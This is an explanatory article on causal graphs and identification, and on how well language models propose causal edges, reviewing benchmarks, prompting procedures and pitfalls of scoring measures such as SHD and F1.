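# Causal graphs proposed by language models: how reliable the edges are and what code must compute

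## Causal graphs and the two jobs of proposing and computing

A causal graph is a diagram of variables joined by arrows, where an arrow from A to B means that A directly affects B. The arrows never form a loop, so no variable can cause itself, even indirectly. The geneticist Sewall Wright drew such diagrams in the 1920s, and from the late 1980s the computer scientist Judea Pearl and others built a formal method around them. Epidemiologists, economists and social scientists use causal graphs mostly to work out what an action would do from observational data alone. Medical researchers start from the graph to determine which variables a study must measure and control. *Causal diagrams for epidemiologic research* (1999) introduced this use to medical readers.

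For a long time, domain experts supplied the arrows in a causal graph, sometimes with help from a statistical search through data. Researchers now also ask large language models to name the arrows, often from little more than a list of variable names. Some go on to ask the model what would follow from an action, which is a different task and goes wrong in different ways.

### One drug, three variables

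Suppose a hospital has records on a drug that helps patients recover. Doctors tend to give it to sicker patients, who recover less often whatever they take. The causal graph has three variables (severity, drug, recovery) and three arrows: severity → drug, severity → recovery and drug → recovery.

Each arrow is a direct edge. Severity also affects recovery indirectly, because it affects who gets the drug and the drug affects who recovers. The direct effect lowers the chance of recovery, and the indirect effect raises it.

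These three variables show the three roles that matter most in what follows. Severity is a confounder, or common cause, of the drug and recovery. The drug is a mediator between severity and recovery because it lies on a path from severity to recovery. Recovery is a collider, or common effect, because the arrows from severity and the drug meet there. A variable's role depends on the path, so a mediator on one path can have a different role on another.

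One variable directly causes another only relative to the set of variables in the graph (*Causal Models*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2018). Suppose the hospital also measures each patient's bacterial load a week after treatment, and the drug works only by killing bacteria. The new graph has drug → bacterial load → recovery, and the arrow from drug to recovery disappears, although the drug itself has not changed. An edge proposed by a person or a machine is therefore right or wrong only relative to a given list of variables.

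The missing arrows in a causal graph make stronger claims than the arrows it contains. Pearl (2009) explains in *Causal inference in statistics* that an arrow only allows for an influence, whose strength must be estimated from data, while a missing arrow claims there is no influence. The drug graph has no arrow from recovery back to severity, which is easy to accept if doctors record severity on admission. It also has no fourth variable, such as wealth, that affects both who gets the drug and who recovers. Assuming that no such variable exists is a much bolder claim, and it is easy to overlook because nothing in the graph shows it.

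### Seeing, doing and imagining

Pearl sorts causal questions into three kinds, which Pearl (2019), in *The Seven Tools of Causal Inference, with Reflections on Machine Learning*, labels association, intervention and counterfactuals. On the drug example they come out like this:

| Kind of question | Notation | In the hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Seeing | P(Y \| X=x) | Among patients who took the drug, what share recovered? |
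| Doing | P(Y \| do(X=x)) | What share would recover if the hospital gave everyone the drug? |
| Imagining | P(Y<sub>x</sub> \| x′, y′) | This patient took the drug and recovered. Would she have recovered without it? |

The recovery rate among patients who took the drug differs from the rate we would see if every patient were given it, because those who took it were sicker than average to begin with. The observed rate therefore understates the drug's benefit, and the drug can even look harmful in the raw records while helping patients at every level of severity.

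The difference between doing and imagining is subtler. Wang, Richardson and Robins (2025), in *Causal Inference*, illustrate it with a bet. Someone offers you $10,000 for predicting a coin flip, and you guess heads and lose. Guessing heads has the same expected payoff as guessing tails, so the average effect of choosing one over the other is zero. But given that you guessed heads and lost, guessing tails would have won you $10,000. Even a perfect experiment leaves this kind of question open. Pearl's 2009 survey gives a medical example. If the same proportion of patients die with a treatment as without it, the treatment may have had no effect on anyone, or it may have saved some patients and killed as many others.

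Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2020), in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, proved that data from one level of this hierarchy are almost never enough to answer questions at a higher level. "Almost never" means that the exceptions form a set of measure zero among all possible causal models. Records of what happened do not by themselves determine what an action would do, however many records there are. Determining that requires information from outside the data, and the graph is a compact way to write that information down.

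### Acting as cutting arrows

To say exactly what "doing" means, one needs slightly more than the graph. A structural causal model is a causal graph plus an equation that gives each variable from its parents (the variables with arrows into it) and a noise term for everything left out. For the hospital:

```
severity = f1(noise1)
drug     = f2(severity, noise2)
recovery = f3(severity, drug, noise3)
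```

The functions can have any shape, and usually nobody knows them. The intervention do(drug = 1) replaces the middle line with drug = 1 and leaves the other two lines unchanged. On the graph, this removes every arrow that points into the drug. The arrow severity → drug disappears because the doctors' habits no longer determine who gets treated, while the arrow drug → recovery remains.

A randomised trial makes the same cut physically. A coin flip decides who takes the drug, so the factors that used to influence that decision no longer do. The cut also explains why an action and an observation give different information. Learning that a patient took the drug is evidence that they were quite ill, but we learn nothing about how ill a patient was by making them take it.

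All this assumes that the intervention leaves the other equations unchanged, a property that Wang and colleagues call autonomy. But if treating everyone exhausted the nursing staff, the recovery equation would also change, and the calculation would be wrong even if every arrow were correct.

### Which paths carry association

A causal graph also implies that certain variables are independent in ordinary data, and a rule called d-separation identifies them. A path is any sequence of arrows connecting two variables, regardless of which way the arrows point. Association can travel along a path unless something blocks it. Holding fixed a variable on the path that is not a collider, such as a mediator or a common cause, blocks the path. In practice, this means comparing only patients who share that variable's value. A collider blocks the path by default, but holding fixed the collider or anything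 it affects can open the path. If a set of variables blocks every path between A and B, then A and B are independent given that set in any data the causal model could generate.

Pearl's 2009 survey illustrates the collider rule with two independent coins. If you know that at least one landed tails and you see heads on one, you can infer that the other is tails. The same effect can appear in the hospital example. Suppose a coin flip assigns the drug, so that drug and severity are unrelated, and severe cases rarely recover without the drug but often recover with it. Among the patients who recovered, nearly all the untreated ones were mild cases, while the treated ones include many severe cases. In that subgroup, the drug is associated with severe illness.

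Using the rule in reverse, to infer a missing arrow from an independence in the data, requires an extra assumption. Severity lowers recovery directly and raises it through the drug. If these two influences cancelled exactly, severity and recovery would look unrelated despite the arrow between them. Faithfulness is the assumption that no such cancellation has occurred. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that, for linear models, the parameter values that cancel form a set of measure zero. Faithfulness is therefore a reasonable working assumption, though a near-cancellation in a small sample can be just as misleading as an exact one.

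### The back-door formula

The records mix two things: what the drug does, and the fact that sicker people take it. The second travels along the path drug ← severity → recovery. Pearl calls such a path a back-door path, because it enters the drug through an arrow pointing into it. Pearl (1995), in *Causal diagrams for empirical research*, gives the test for a set of variables Z that removes the mixture. No member of Z may be a descendant of the treatment (something the treatment affects, directly or not), and Z must block every back-door path. If Z passes, then

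P(Y | do(X=x)) = Σ<sub>z</sub> P(Y | x, z) P(z)

In the hospital example, to find the recovery rate if every patient were treated, one averages the recovery rates of treated patients at each level of severity, weighting each level by its share of all patients, P(z). The observed recovery rate among the treated, P(Y | x), differs only in that it weights each level by P(z | x), its share of the treated patients, who are sicker.

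The formula follows from the cut. The joint probability of the three variables is P(z) P(x | z) P(y | x, z), with one factor for each variable given its parents. Setting the drug from outside deletes the factor P(x | z), which described how doctors choose the drug. This leaves P(z) P(y | x, z), and summing over z gives the formula.

The sum yields a number whatever z is, even if z is the week-later bacterial load instead of severity. With bacterial load, the number is wrong for the drug's total effect, because comparing treated and untreated patients with the same bacterial load removes the benefit that the drug delivers by lowering it. If nothing confounds drug and recovery in that setting, the correct answer is the plain recovery rate P(Y | x), with no adjustment. A graph with severity as the third variable and a graph with bacterial load as the third variable, each with all three pairs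 connected, fit the same tables of data, so no calculation on a table without column names can choose between the two answers. Pearl makes the same point about a three-variable graph of this shape in the 2019 article. Because every pair is connected, the graph has no testable implications, and the estimate rests entirely on the assumptions behind the arrows.

Adjusting for every available variable can introduce bias. Suppose wealth affects who gets the drug, frailty affects who recovers, and both affect whether a patient has been in hospital before. Earlier admission is then a collider on the path drug ← wealth → admission ← frailty → recovery. Adjusting for it alone opens this path, which was closed, even though admission comes before treatment and is statistically related to both drug and recovery, as a confounder would be. For this sort of reason, Pearl warns in the 2009 survey against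 the common habit of conditioning on as many pre-treatment measurements as possible.

Identification means deciding from the graph whether the available data can yield an effect, and by which formula. When the back-door test fails, another formula may still work. No formula works if two models with the same graph and the same observable data give different effects.

### Why data can leave an arrow without a direction

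Data alone cannot always determine which way the arrows in a causal graph point. Suppose severity affects recovery only through the drug, so that the graph is the chain severity → drug → recovery. The fork severity ← drug → recovery, in which the drug is a common cause of the other two, fits the data equally well, even though it makes no sense if doctors record severity before they prescribe. If z is severity and x is the drug, Bayes' law gives P(z) P(x | z) = P(x) P(z | x), so the fork can produce any distribution that the chain can. Verma and Pearl (1990), in *Equivalence and Synthesis of Causal Models*, use this argument on three abstract variables. The only independence that either graph implies is that severity and recovery are unrelated among patients with the same treatment.

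Graphs that imply the same independences are Markov equivalent and form a Markov equivalence class. The chain severity → drug → recovery and its reverse, recovery → drug → severity, are in the same class. The collider severity → drug ← recovery is not, because it makes severity and recovery independent across all records but generally dependent among records with the same drug value. Verma and Pearl's general test is that two graphs are equivalent when they connect the same pairs of variables and have the same uncoupled colliders, meaning colliders whose two causes have no arrow between them.

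A method that relies on independences alone can therefore return only the class, which researchers usually draw as a partly directed graph, with plain lines where the members' arrows differ in direction. Independences reveal even less about the hospital's actual graph, with all three arrows, than about the chain. Every pair of variables is connected, so there are no uncoupled colliders, and all six ways of directing the three lines without a loop are equivalent. A researcher can learn from independences in the data that the three variables are related, but nothing about which affects which.

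Information or assumptions from outside the table of observations can help determine which way the arrows point. Knowing the order of events in time helps a great deal. If severity comes before the drug and the drug before recovery, each of the three arrows can point only one way. Assumptions about the form of the equations also help. For instance, if the equations are linear and the noise does not follow a bell curve, the data determine the directions, provided there are no hidden common causes. Experiments help by actually removing the arrows into the variable that the experimenter sets.

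### Proposing and computing

Proposing the arrows takes knowledge of the world, such as that doctors treat the sickest first, that severity comes before the prescription, or that wealth might matter in this hospital. None of this can be derived from rules. Once the arrows are in place, computing their consequences only requires following rules. Pearl made this distinction in the 1995 paper, whose stated purpose is "not to validate or repudiate such domain-specific assumptions" but to test whether they suffice for calculating an effect.

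Language models have attracted most interest for the job of proposing causal graphs, since they are trained on a great deal of text about what affects what. In *Large Language Models for Causal Discovery*, Wan, Lu and colleagues sort the uses into three: asking a model for edges directly, asking it to correct a graph that a statistical method has found, and giving its answers to such a method as prior knowledge. A typical prompt in their survey asks whether lung cancer causes smoking or smoking causes lung cancer.

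In *Causal Discovery in the Era of Agents*, Zheng, Verma and colleagues (2026) argue that AI agents "should not supply edges, orientations, priors, constraints or causal conclusions". Once a model's output enters the search, they argue, it is hard to tell whether an arrow in the result came from the data, common belief in the training text, the wording of the prompt or an invented mechanism. Their platform lets agents inspect data, recommend methods and explain results, while formal algorithms produce the graph and a user must approve any outside constraint.

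The point about provenance seems right, and it is a good reason to record where every arrow came from. Outside knowledge is still needed. In the hospital triangle, no algorithm can direct any of the lines from independences alone, so the directions have to come from a person, the order of events in time, an experiment or a further assumption about the equations. Whether a language model's guess is a useful draft for that person to check is an empirical question that depends on how often the guesses are right.

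The computing job is far less open to dispute. Pearl describes it in the 2019 article as an engine that takes the assumptions (the graph), the query and the data as inputs. It turns the query into a formula, estimates the formula from the data, and reports how well the data fit what the graph implies. If no formula exists, the engine should stop and report failure. Many kinds of query have complete algorithms, meaning that if the algorithm fails to find a formula, none exists under those assumptions.

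A program can do that work, and typed code suits it. In typed code, variables, edges and queries have declared kinds, so the program rejects malformed inputs and always gives the same result for the same input. In the hospital case, the code would declare the drug as a yes-or-no treatment, an edge as an ordered pair of declared variables, and a query as a treatment, a value for it and an outcome. The program would then reject an edge from "illness", which is undeclared, and a check for loops would reject an arrow from recovery back to severity. The back-door test, the search for a formula and the sum over z are all fixed procedures, and a language model that works through them in prose may make a mistake at any step without any sign of it. But the checks cannot detect a well-formed edge that is wrong. If severity → drug were reversed, so that the drug affected severity, every declaration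 would still hold and the graph would still have no loop. The program would treat severity as a mediator, drop the adjustment and correctly compute the raw recovery rate among the treated from the wrong graph.

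## Asking a language model for edges

Researchers usually ask a language model for a causal graph by giving it a list of variables with a one-line description of each, and no data. The main choice is how much of the graph to ask for in one question, which strongly affects the number of questions needed. The table shows that number for three published graphs often used as tests: a 7-variable network for lung disease, the 37-variable Alarm network for monitoring patients, and the 186-variable Munin network for diagnosing nerve and muscle disorders.

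| Procedure | Questions for n variables | n = 7 | n = 37 | n = 186 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes or no for each ordered pair | n(n−1) | 42 | 1,332 | 34,410 |
| One three-way question for each pair | n(n−1)/2 | 21 | 666 | 17,205 |
| Order within every group of three | n(n−1)(n−2)/6 | 35 | 7,770 | 1,055,240 |
| Breadth-first, one variable at a time | at most n+1 | 8 | 38 | 187 |
| Graph-of-Thoughts | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
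| Whole graph at once | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

### A question for every pair

The most literal method asks about each possible arrow separately. For the three hospital variables, one of the six prompts might be:

```
Setting: adult patients admitted to one hospital.
Variables: severity (how ill on admission),
           drug (given or not), recovery (yes or no).
Does severity affect recovery by any route that
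skips the other variables listed? Reply yes or no.
```

A yes answer adds the arrow severity → recovery to the graph. In *From Causal Plausibility to Causal Reliability*, Kumar, Adl Zarabi and colleagues (2026) asked 12 open-weight models such questions about six published graphs, using five prompt styles. This took about 2.5 million questions, so they left out the other 29 graphs in the collection they used.

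A program can easily read a yes or a no, and fewer than 0.2% of the replies in that study lacked a usable answer. No question depends on an earlier one, so a researcher can send them all at once, and a bad answer to one does not affect the others.

Because the model answers each question independently, its answers can contradict each other. It can answer yes to both severity → drug and drug → severity, or produce a longer loop that no single answer reveals. In *Causal Order* (2023), Vashishtha, Reddy and colleagues asked GPT-4 about every pair of variables in Child, a 20-variable network for heart disease in newborns, and the combined answers contained more than 10,000 loops.

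Asking a three-way question (A affects B, B affects A, or no direct edge) halves the number of queries and rules out arrows in both directions between the same two variables, but it does not prevent longer loops. Kumar and colleagues tried it with four models, and it did not reliably improve the graphs. With it, Llama-3.3-70B found 80% of the true edges instead of 8%, but added so many false ones that its graphs needed more than four times as many corrections as before. The order of the two names also mattered. On Munin, two of the four models never found an edge running from the second-named variable to the first. *CauTion* (2026) guards against this kind of bias by asking about each pair's direction twice and counting only the pairs where both answers agree.

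### Why direction is easier than directness

*Causal Reasoning and Large Language Models* (Kıcıman, Ness and colleagues, 2023) prompted much of the early interest in pairwise questions. Kıcıman and colleagues tested models on about a hundred pairs of real quantities, such as altitude and temperature, whose causal direction is known. Earlier methods had tried to infer the direction from the numbers, but the language models were given only the variables' names. GPT-4 scored 97%, 13 percentage points above the best earlier method.

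They also tried to recover a full graph by asking about every pair of variables, but the graph had only 12. They warned that the models failed in unpredictable ways. They also found signs that GPT-4 had memorised part of the cause-effect collection, though they did not think memorisation could explain all of their results.

The 97% score is weak evidence of how well a model can draw a graph. When we already know that two quantities are related, the model only has to choose which one causes the other. Guessing gets half of these right, and one fact is often enough to decide, such as that weather does not change a town's altitude or that a prescription does not change how ill the patient was on arrival. To decide whether a direct edge exists, the model must also rule out that routes through the other variables fully explain the relationship, so it needs to know what those variables are. The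 templates that Kumar and colleagues used describe the domain and the two variables but do not list the others.

Large graphs also have very few of their possible edges. Munin has 273 edges among 34,410 ordered pairs of variables. A model that found every true edge but wrongly answered yes to 1% of the remaining pairs would add 341 false edges, so most of the edges in its graph would be false.

*LLM-Augmented Causal Discovery* (Kitson and Constantinou, 2026) merged answers from three inexpensive models on 26 networks and found them better at directing edges than at finding them. The merged answers contained only 60% of the true edges, but 96% of those pointed the right way. Among the false edges, 31% joined variables that were related only through a mediator and 7% were true edges reversed. The 96% probably overstates the models' ability to judge direction somewhat, since the edges they found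 are likely to be the ones whose direction is most obvious. It may also depend on how the question is asked. When Kumar and colleagues asked about each direction separately, without forcing a choice between them, their models answered yes to 36% of the reversed edges.

### Asking only for the order

Vashishtha and colleagues conclude that we should ask for a causal order instead of edges. A causal order lists the variables so that every cause comes before its effects. Unlike an edge, it does not depend on whether an influence is direct. In the hospital example, the drug comes before recovery whether or not bacterial load is on the list.

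Even a perfect expert who knows the true graph can add false edges if they see only two variables at a time. Asked whether A causes B, the expert correctly answers yes whenever a directed path runs from A to B, so the resulting graph has a false edge for every pair connected only indirectly. For example, a chain of seven variables, each affecting the next, has 6 edges, but the expert says yes to 21 pairs and so adds 15 false edges. The expert's graph still implies the correct order of the variables.

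For many purposes, a correct causal order is enough. If there are no hidden common causes, adjusting for every variable that comes before the treatment in that order always passes the back-door test. This is true even in the earlier example, where adjusting for a previous hospital admission introduced bias, as long as wealth and frailty are both on the list. Adjusting for them too blocks the path that adjusting for admission opens. If they are unmeasured, adjusting for the earlier variables is no longer guaranteed to pass the test.

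The drawback is that an order doesn't specify which arrows are missing. We can't use it to determine whether the drug works only through bacterial load, and data can't contradict it. Researchers therefore often pass it to a discovery algorithm that looks for the edges in data.

Language models make mistakes, and if their pairwise answers contain a loop, no causal order fits them all. Vashishtha and colleagues reduce this problem by asking about three variables at a time, telling the model to avoid loops among the three, and taking a majority vote for each pair over all the groups that contain it. With GPT-3.5 on the Child network, pairwise questions produced thousands of loops. Asking about three variables at a time, with GPT-4 breaking ties, produced none, and the resulting order contradicted only one of the 25 true edges.

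The number of questions grows with the cube of the number of variables, to more than a million for Munin, although asking about a fixed number of groups per pair would require fewer. The method can also leave variables out of the order, as it did with 13 of the 22 variables in a graph of nerve pain.

*Dynamic Expert-Guided Model Averaging for Causal Discovery* (2026) uses a simpler prompt that tells the model to assume two variables are causally related, perhaps indirectly, and asks which is more plausibly upstream. This limits the model to judging causal direction, the task models do best, but something else has to establish that the variables are related.

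### One variable at a time

Jiralerspong, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Causal Graph Discovery Using Large Language Models*, cut the number of questions by asking for all the effects of one variable in a single answer. Their method is a breadth-first search, which works outward from the starting points of the graph:

1. The model sees the full list and names the variables that nothing else on it affects. These go into a queue.
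2. The program takes the next variable from the queue, shows the model the arrows found so far, and asks which variables this one causes.
3. The program adds each proposed arrow unless it would close a loop, and puts any newly named variables at the end of the queue.
4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat until the queue is empty.

The breadth-first search never produces a graph with a loop, because the program checks every edge. With GPT-4 on the Child graph, which has 25 true edges, pairwise questions gave 61 edges, about 10 of them correct, while the breadth-first search gave 27, 12 of them correct. On a graph of nerve pain with 221 variables and 770 edges, the search proposed 331 edges, 58% of them correct. Jiralerspong and colleagues did not run the pairwise method on that graph because it would have needed 24,310 questions even at one per pair.

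Early mistakes persist in this search. If it has accepted drug → severity, the loop check will later reject the correct arrow, severity → drug. And if the model leaves a true starting point out of its first answer, and no other variable's list of effects includes it, the variable never enters the queue and the graph will lack every arrow out of it.

### The whole graph in one answer

The procedure that needs the fewest queries gives the model the complete list of variables and asks for all the edges. It is also the only procedure in which one question contains everything needed to judge whether an edge is direct, and the model must decide every pair in one answer.

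*CausalGraphBench* (Babakov, Reiter and Bugarín, 2025) used GPT-4o to compare a single request for the whole graph with methods that need more requests. On graphs of up to 10 variables, pairwise questions added 1.49 false edges and missed 0.18 true edges for every edge in the reference graph. Questions about groups of three variables added more false edges (2.04) but missed fewer true ones (0.10). Breadth-first search added 0.61 and missed 0.58. The single request added the fewest false edges, 0.26, and missed 0.39.

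So GPT-4o made fewer errors overall when asked once, but most of them were missed edges. Across all 35 graphs, including the largest, it missed 68% of the true edges with a single request. The poor result for groups of three does not contradict Vashishtha and colleagues, because Babakov and colleagues scored the edges, not the order, and many of the extra edges may be indirect influences that fit the correct order.

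Network size used to be a harder limit. In *Scalability of Bayesian Network Structure Elicitation with Large Language Models*, Babakov, Reiter and Bugarín (2024) found that GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 could not work out what all 186 variables in the Munin network stood for, and that a network of 413 variables was too large for any of the models' prompts. Longer context windows have since removed the prompt-length problem. Models can still omit edges, and this is hard to notice when they return the whole graph at once, because the answer doesn't show whether a missing edge was rejected or never evaluated. Pairwise questioning gives an explicit no for each absent edge.

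### Merging several whole graphs

One remedy is to ask for several complete graphs and combine them. *Graph-of-Thoughts for LLM Causal Discovery with a Fairness-Pathway Case Study* (Nagesh, Khatibi and colleagues, August 2026) does this in three requests. The name Graph-of-Thoughts comes from an earlier prompting method that generates several partial solutions, scores them and merges the best.

The first request to the model produces three candidate graphs. A program scores them and sends the best two back to the model to merge, then deletes any edge in the merged graph that neither candidate contained. A third request asks the model to remove weakly justified edges and add missing ones. Finally, the program inserts the surviving edges one by one, starting with those that the most candidates proposed, and skips any that would create a cycle.

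The score gives a graph one point per edge, rewards it for having no loops, and penalises it for being very sparse or very dense. The penalties are too small to outweigh the points for extra edges, so among loop-free candidates, the one with more edges always scores higher. In practice, the program discards the sparsest.

Nagesh and colleagues compared the method with pairwise questions and breadth-first search on two graphs, Child and an 11-variable graph of Alzheimer's disease with 19 edges. They used gpt-4o-mini, a small model from July 2024, and ran each method five times on each graph. The table gives the average F1, which combines the share of proposed edges that are right with the share of true edges found (1 is perfect), and the average number of edges to add, remove or reverse to reach the reference graph. The edit counts leave out runs that produced a graph with a loop.

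| Method | Requests, Alzheimer's / Child | F1, Alzheimer's | Edits, Alzheimer's | F1, Child | Edits, Child |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise | 55 / 190 | 0.586 | 17.8 | 0.223 | 111.7 |
| Breadth-first | at most 12 / 21 | 0.653 | 13.0 | 0.127 | 37.5 |
| Graph-of-Thoughts | 3 / 3 | 0.691 | 9.4 | 0.298 | 27.6 |

Graph-of-Thoughts did best on every measure and was the only method that never produced a loop, but the evidence is thin. In seven of the eight comparisons with the other two methods, the 95% interval for the difference excluded zero, but none stayed significant after correction for the eight comparisons. On Child, the win means little in absolute terms, because a graph with no edges would need only 25 edits to match the true graph, fewer than the average graph from any of the three methods.

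Nagesh and colleagues also reused the stored answers to test the effect of leaving out steps. A single candidate graph averaged an F1 of 0.654 on Alzheimer's and 0.215 on Child, and a majority vote over the three candidates reached 0.675 and 0.235. So on the Alzheimer's graph, one request for the whole graph did about as well as the breadth-first search, and merging the three candidates raised the F1 slightly.

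The method's omissions can matter more than its average score. In the Alzheimer's reference graph, a patient's sex affects the score on a cognitive test only through brain volume. None of the five Graph-of-Thoughts runs kept that path, and four left sex with no edges. Every candidate had proposed at least one edge out of sex, but in three runs the model removed all that had survived the merge when the final request told it to cut weakly justified edges. Pairwise questioning instead added a direct edge from sex to the test score, which the reference graph lacks, in four of five runs.

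Nagesh and colleagues recommend checking the paths in a graph that an analysis will use. For the Alzheimer's graph, that would take only a few more questions about sex and brain volume, with the full list of variables included.

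## Scoring the proposed edges

Researchers score a proposed graph by comparing it edge by edge with a reference graph, usually one that domain experts have published. The results so far are F1 scores and edit counts. Both can mislead when the true graph has few edges, as most causal graphs do.

### The measures on a four-variable graph

Take the hospital variables with bacterial load included. Suppose the reference graph has four edges: severity → drug, severity → recovery, drug → bacterial load and bacterial load → recovery. A model proposes five:

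```
severity → recovery         correct
drug → bacterial load       correct
bacterial load → recovery   correct
drug → recovery             false (the influence is indirect)
drug → severity             false (reversed)
```

The model also misses severity → drug because it proposes that edge in reverse. Four variables make 12 ordered pairs, and it is wrong about three of them.

| Measure | Definition | This model | A graph with no edges |
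|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | share of proposed edges that are in the reference graph | 3/5 = 0.60 | undefined |
| Recall | share of reference edges that the model proposed | 3/4 = 0.75 | 0 |
| F1 | 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall) | 0.67 | 0 |
| Accuracy | share of ordered pairs judged correctly | 9/12 = 0.75 | 8/12 = 0.67 |
| Structural Hamming distance (SHD) | edits that turn the proposed graph into the reference graph | 2 or 3 | 4 |

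The SHD has two values because researchers count reversed edges differently. *CausaLab* (2026), an environment for testing models on interactive causal discovery, counts a reversal as one error, so this graph scores 2, one for the extra edge drug → recovery and one for the reversed edge drug → severity. Babakov and colleagues count a reversal as two errors, which gives a score of 3. Kumar and colleagues' published results add up only if a reversal counts as one error.

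A raw count of edits grows with the size of the graph, so researchers normalise it, but they divide by different quantities. Kumar and colleagues divide by the number of ordered pairs, n(n−1), which gives 2/12 = 0.17 here. Jiralerspong and colleagues divide by n², which gives 3/16 = 0.19. Babakov and colleagues divide by the number of edges in the reference graph, which gives 3/4 = 0.75. Anyone comparing normalised distances from two studies has to check which formula each one used.

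Jiralerspong and colleagues also report a ratio meant to be fairer to methods that propose many edges. It divides a method's distance by the distance of a graph with equally many edges, all of them wrong. In the example, the all-wrong graph would have five wrong edges and four missing ones, for 9 errors. The model made 3, so the ratio is 0.33. This ratio always equals 1 minus F1, so reporting both adds no information.

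### An empty graph is hard to beat

Munin1, the nerve-and-muscle network, has so few edges that a program answering no to every question has 99.2% accuracy. Normalised SHD has the same weakness as accuracy, since it is roughly the share of pairs that the model got wrong.

The next table compares Kumar and colleagues' models with two trivial baselines, one that proposes no edges and one that proposes every possible edge. The second has perfect recall, and its precision equals the share of pairs that are true edges. Lower normalised SHD and higher F1 are better. "Small" models have 4 to 14 billion parameters and "large" ones 31 to 72 billion.

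| Graph | Variables | Edges | SHD, no edges | SHD, small | SHD, large | F1, every edge | F1, small | F1, large |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AsiaM (lung disease) | 7 | 8 | 0.190 | 0.281 | 0.141 | 0.32 | 0.478 | 0.680 |
| River Status (ecology) | 15 | 25 | 0.119 | 0.357 | 0.292 | 0.21 | 0.281 | 0.299 |
| COVID (vaccine risks) | 20 | 26 | 0.068 | 0.191 | 0.104 | 0.13 | 0.280 | 0.403 |
| Coal Gasifier (industrial failure) | 39 | 39 | 0.026 | 0.288 | 0.225 | 0.05 | 0.078 | 0.095 |
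| Hepar2 (liver disease) | 70 | 123 | 0.025 | 0.265 | 0.191 | 0.05 | 0.106 | 0.143 |
| Munin1 (nerve and muscle) | 186 | 273 | 0.008 | 0.326 | 0.269 | 0.02 | 0.031 | 0.031 |

Only the large models on AsiaM came closer, on average, to the reference graph than an empty graph does, and some of them may have learned that graph in training. On Munin1, the large models' average distance of 0.269 means their graphs need about 9,300 edits to match the reference, while an empty graph needs 273.

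A researcher who picks the method with the lowest SHD on a large network will tend to pick the one that proposes the fewest edges, even though a draft with 61% correct edges is more useful than an empty graph. F1 avoids this problem because the empty graph scores zero. But F1 also has a baseline, the score from proposing every possible edge, which depends on how dense the graph is. An F1 of 0.3 is poor on River Status, where that baseline is 0.21, but would be excellent on Munin1.

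Kumar and colleagues found that every model had a higher F1 on River Status than any model had on Coal Gasifier or Munin1. They link this partly to River Status having plain-language descriptions, while the other two graphs use codes and technical terms. Some of the gap arises because random guessing is more accurate on River Status. Relative to chance, River Status was the large models' worst graph. On it, 21.6% of their edges were right, 1.8 times the 11.9% expected from random guessing. The ratio was 6 on COVID and 2.3 on Munin1.

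A fairer test compares a method's graph with random graphs of the same density. *Nonasymptotic causal structure learning in generalized linear DAGs with continuous optimization* (2026) does this for a method that learns graphs from data. For each run, the paper draws a random loop-free graph with the same number of edges as the estimated graph, and it reports how often the random graph does at least as well. The same check would work for graphs from language models, and it needs no extra queries.

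### CausalBN-Bench and CausalGraphBench

*CausalBN-Bench* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2024) tested 19 models of an earlier generation, from BERT to GPT-4 Turbo, on 15 networks from bnlearn, a public repository. The models had to judge whether two variables are correlated, whether an edge joins them in either direction, and which way it points. The best models scored close to conventional discovery algorithms on small networks, but often less than half as high on networks of more than 50 variables. The algorithms learn from data, while the models had to rely mostly on variable names. When the prompt included 500 rows of data, only the newest closed models could use them.

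The graphs from these older models were also far too dense, with most of the correct edges and many wrong ones. The models recognised chains well but colliders badly, probably in part because they added too many edges. In a collider such as wealth → admission ← frailty, the two causes have no arrow between them, and a model that proposes too many edges tends to add one. Independences in data can direct arrows only through uncoupled colliders like this, so the extra edge also removes a feature that could be used to direct the other two arrows.

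Babakov and colleagues assembled CausalGraphBench, a set of 35 graphs that includes the six Kumar and colleagues used. They started with 163 published networks but found machine-readable files for only 19. They copied other graphs by hand from figures in papers, which limited them mostly to graphs of 20 variables or fewer. The median graph has 16 variables and 21 edges. GPT-4o wrote the variable descriptions after reading each source paper.

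Normalized SHD divides the structural Hamming distance by the number of true edges, so an empty graph always scores 1.0. When asked for the whole graph in a single request, GPT-4o averaged 0.65 on graphs of up to 10 variables, 0.96 on those of up to 50, and 1.0 on all 35 graphs, the same as an empty graph would score. More elaborate methods made no significant difference. Asking the model to review its own edges gave 0.96, a vote among three simulated experts gave 1.06, and fine-tuning on the other graphs in the collection gave 1.10.

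GPT-4o's score of 1.0 came mainly from missing true edges, while the models in Kumar and colleagues' tests mostly added false ones. Structural Hamming distance (SHD) adds both kinds of error together, so it doesn't show which kind a model tends to make.

### What 2.5 million answers show

Kumar and colleagues tested seven small and five large models from the Qwen, Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Phi families, using five prompts. One prompt gave only the names of the two variables and the field, and another added a definition of each variable. The other three asked for step-by-step reasoning, showed five solved examples, or did both.

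Recall was higher than precision in 68 of the 72 combinations of model and graph, and in 305 of the 360 combinations of model, graph and prompt. The models found a good share of the true edges by answering yes very often. Gemma-4-31B, given definitions, found 214 of Munin1's 273 edges but also proposed about 12,000 that aren't in the reference graph, so a person checking its output would read more than 50 wrong edges for each right one.

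Solved examples and step-by-step reasoning often raised recall without a matching gain in precision. The choice of examples may partly explain this. Three of the five had the answer yes, although fewer than one pair in a hundred on Munin1 is an edge. The two with the answer no were about exercise and income, and height and intelligence. None of the five showed the hard case, in which A affects B only through a third variable.

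Larger models did better on familiar subjects. Mean F1 rose from 0.478 to 0.680 on AsiaM and from 0.280 to 0.403 on COVID. It rose by less than 0.04 on River Status, Coal Gasifier and Hepar2, and did not change on Munin1.

### Which false edges the models propose

Kumar and colleagues sorted the pairs without an edge into three groups: pairs where the true edge runs the other way, pairs where the first variable affects the second only indirectly, and all the rest.

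| Pair in the reference graph | Questions | Wrongly called an edge | Share of all false edges |
|---|---|---|---|
| True edge runs the other way | 29,559 | 36.0% | 1.5% |
| Influence is only indirect | 161,520 | 40.0% | 9.1% |
| Neither | 2,256,303 | 28.2% | 89.4% |

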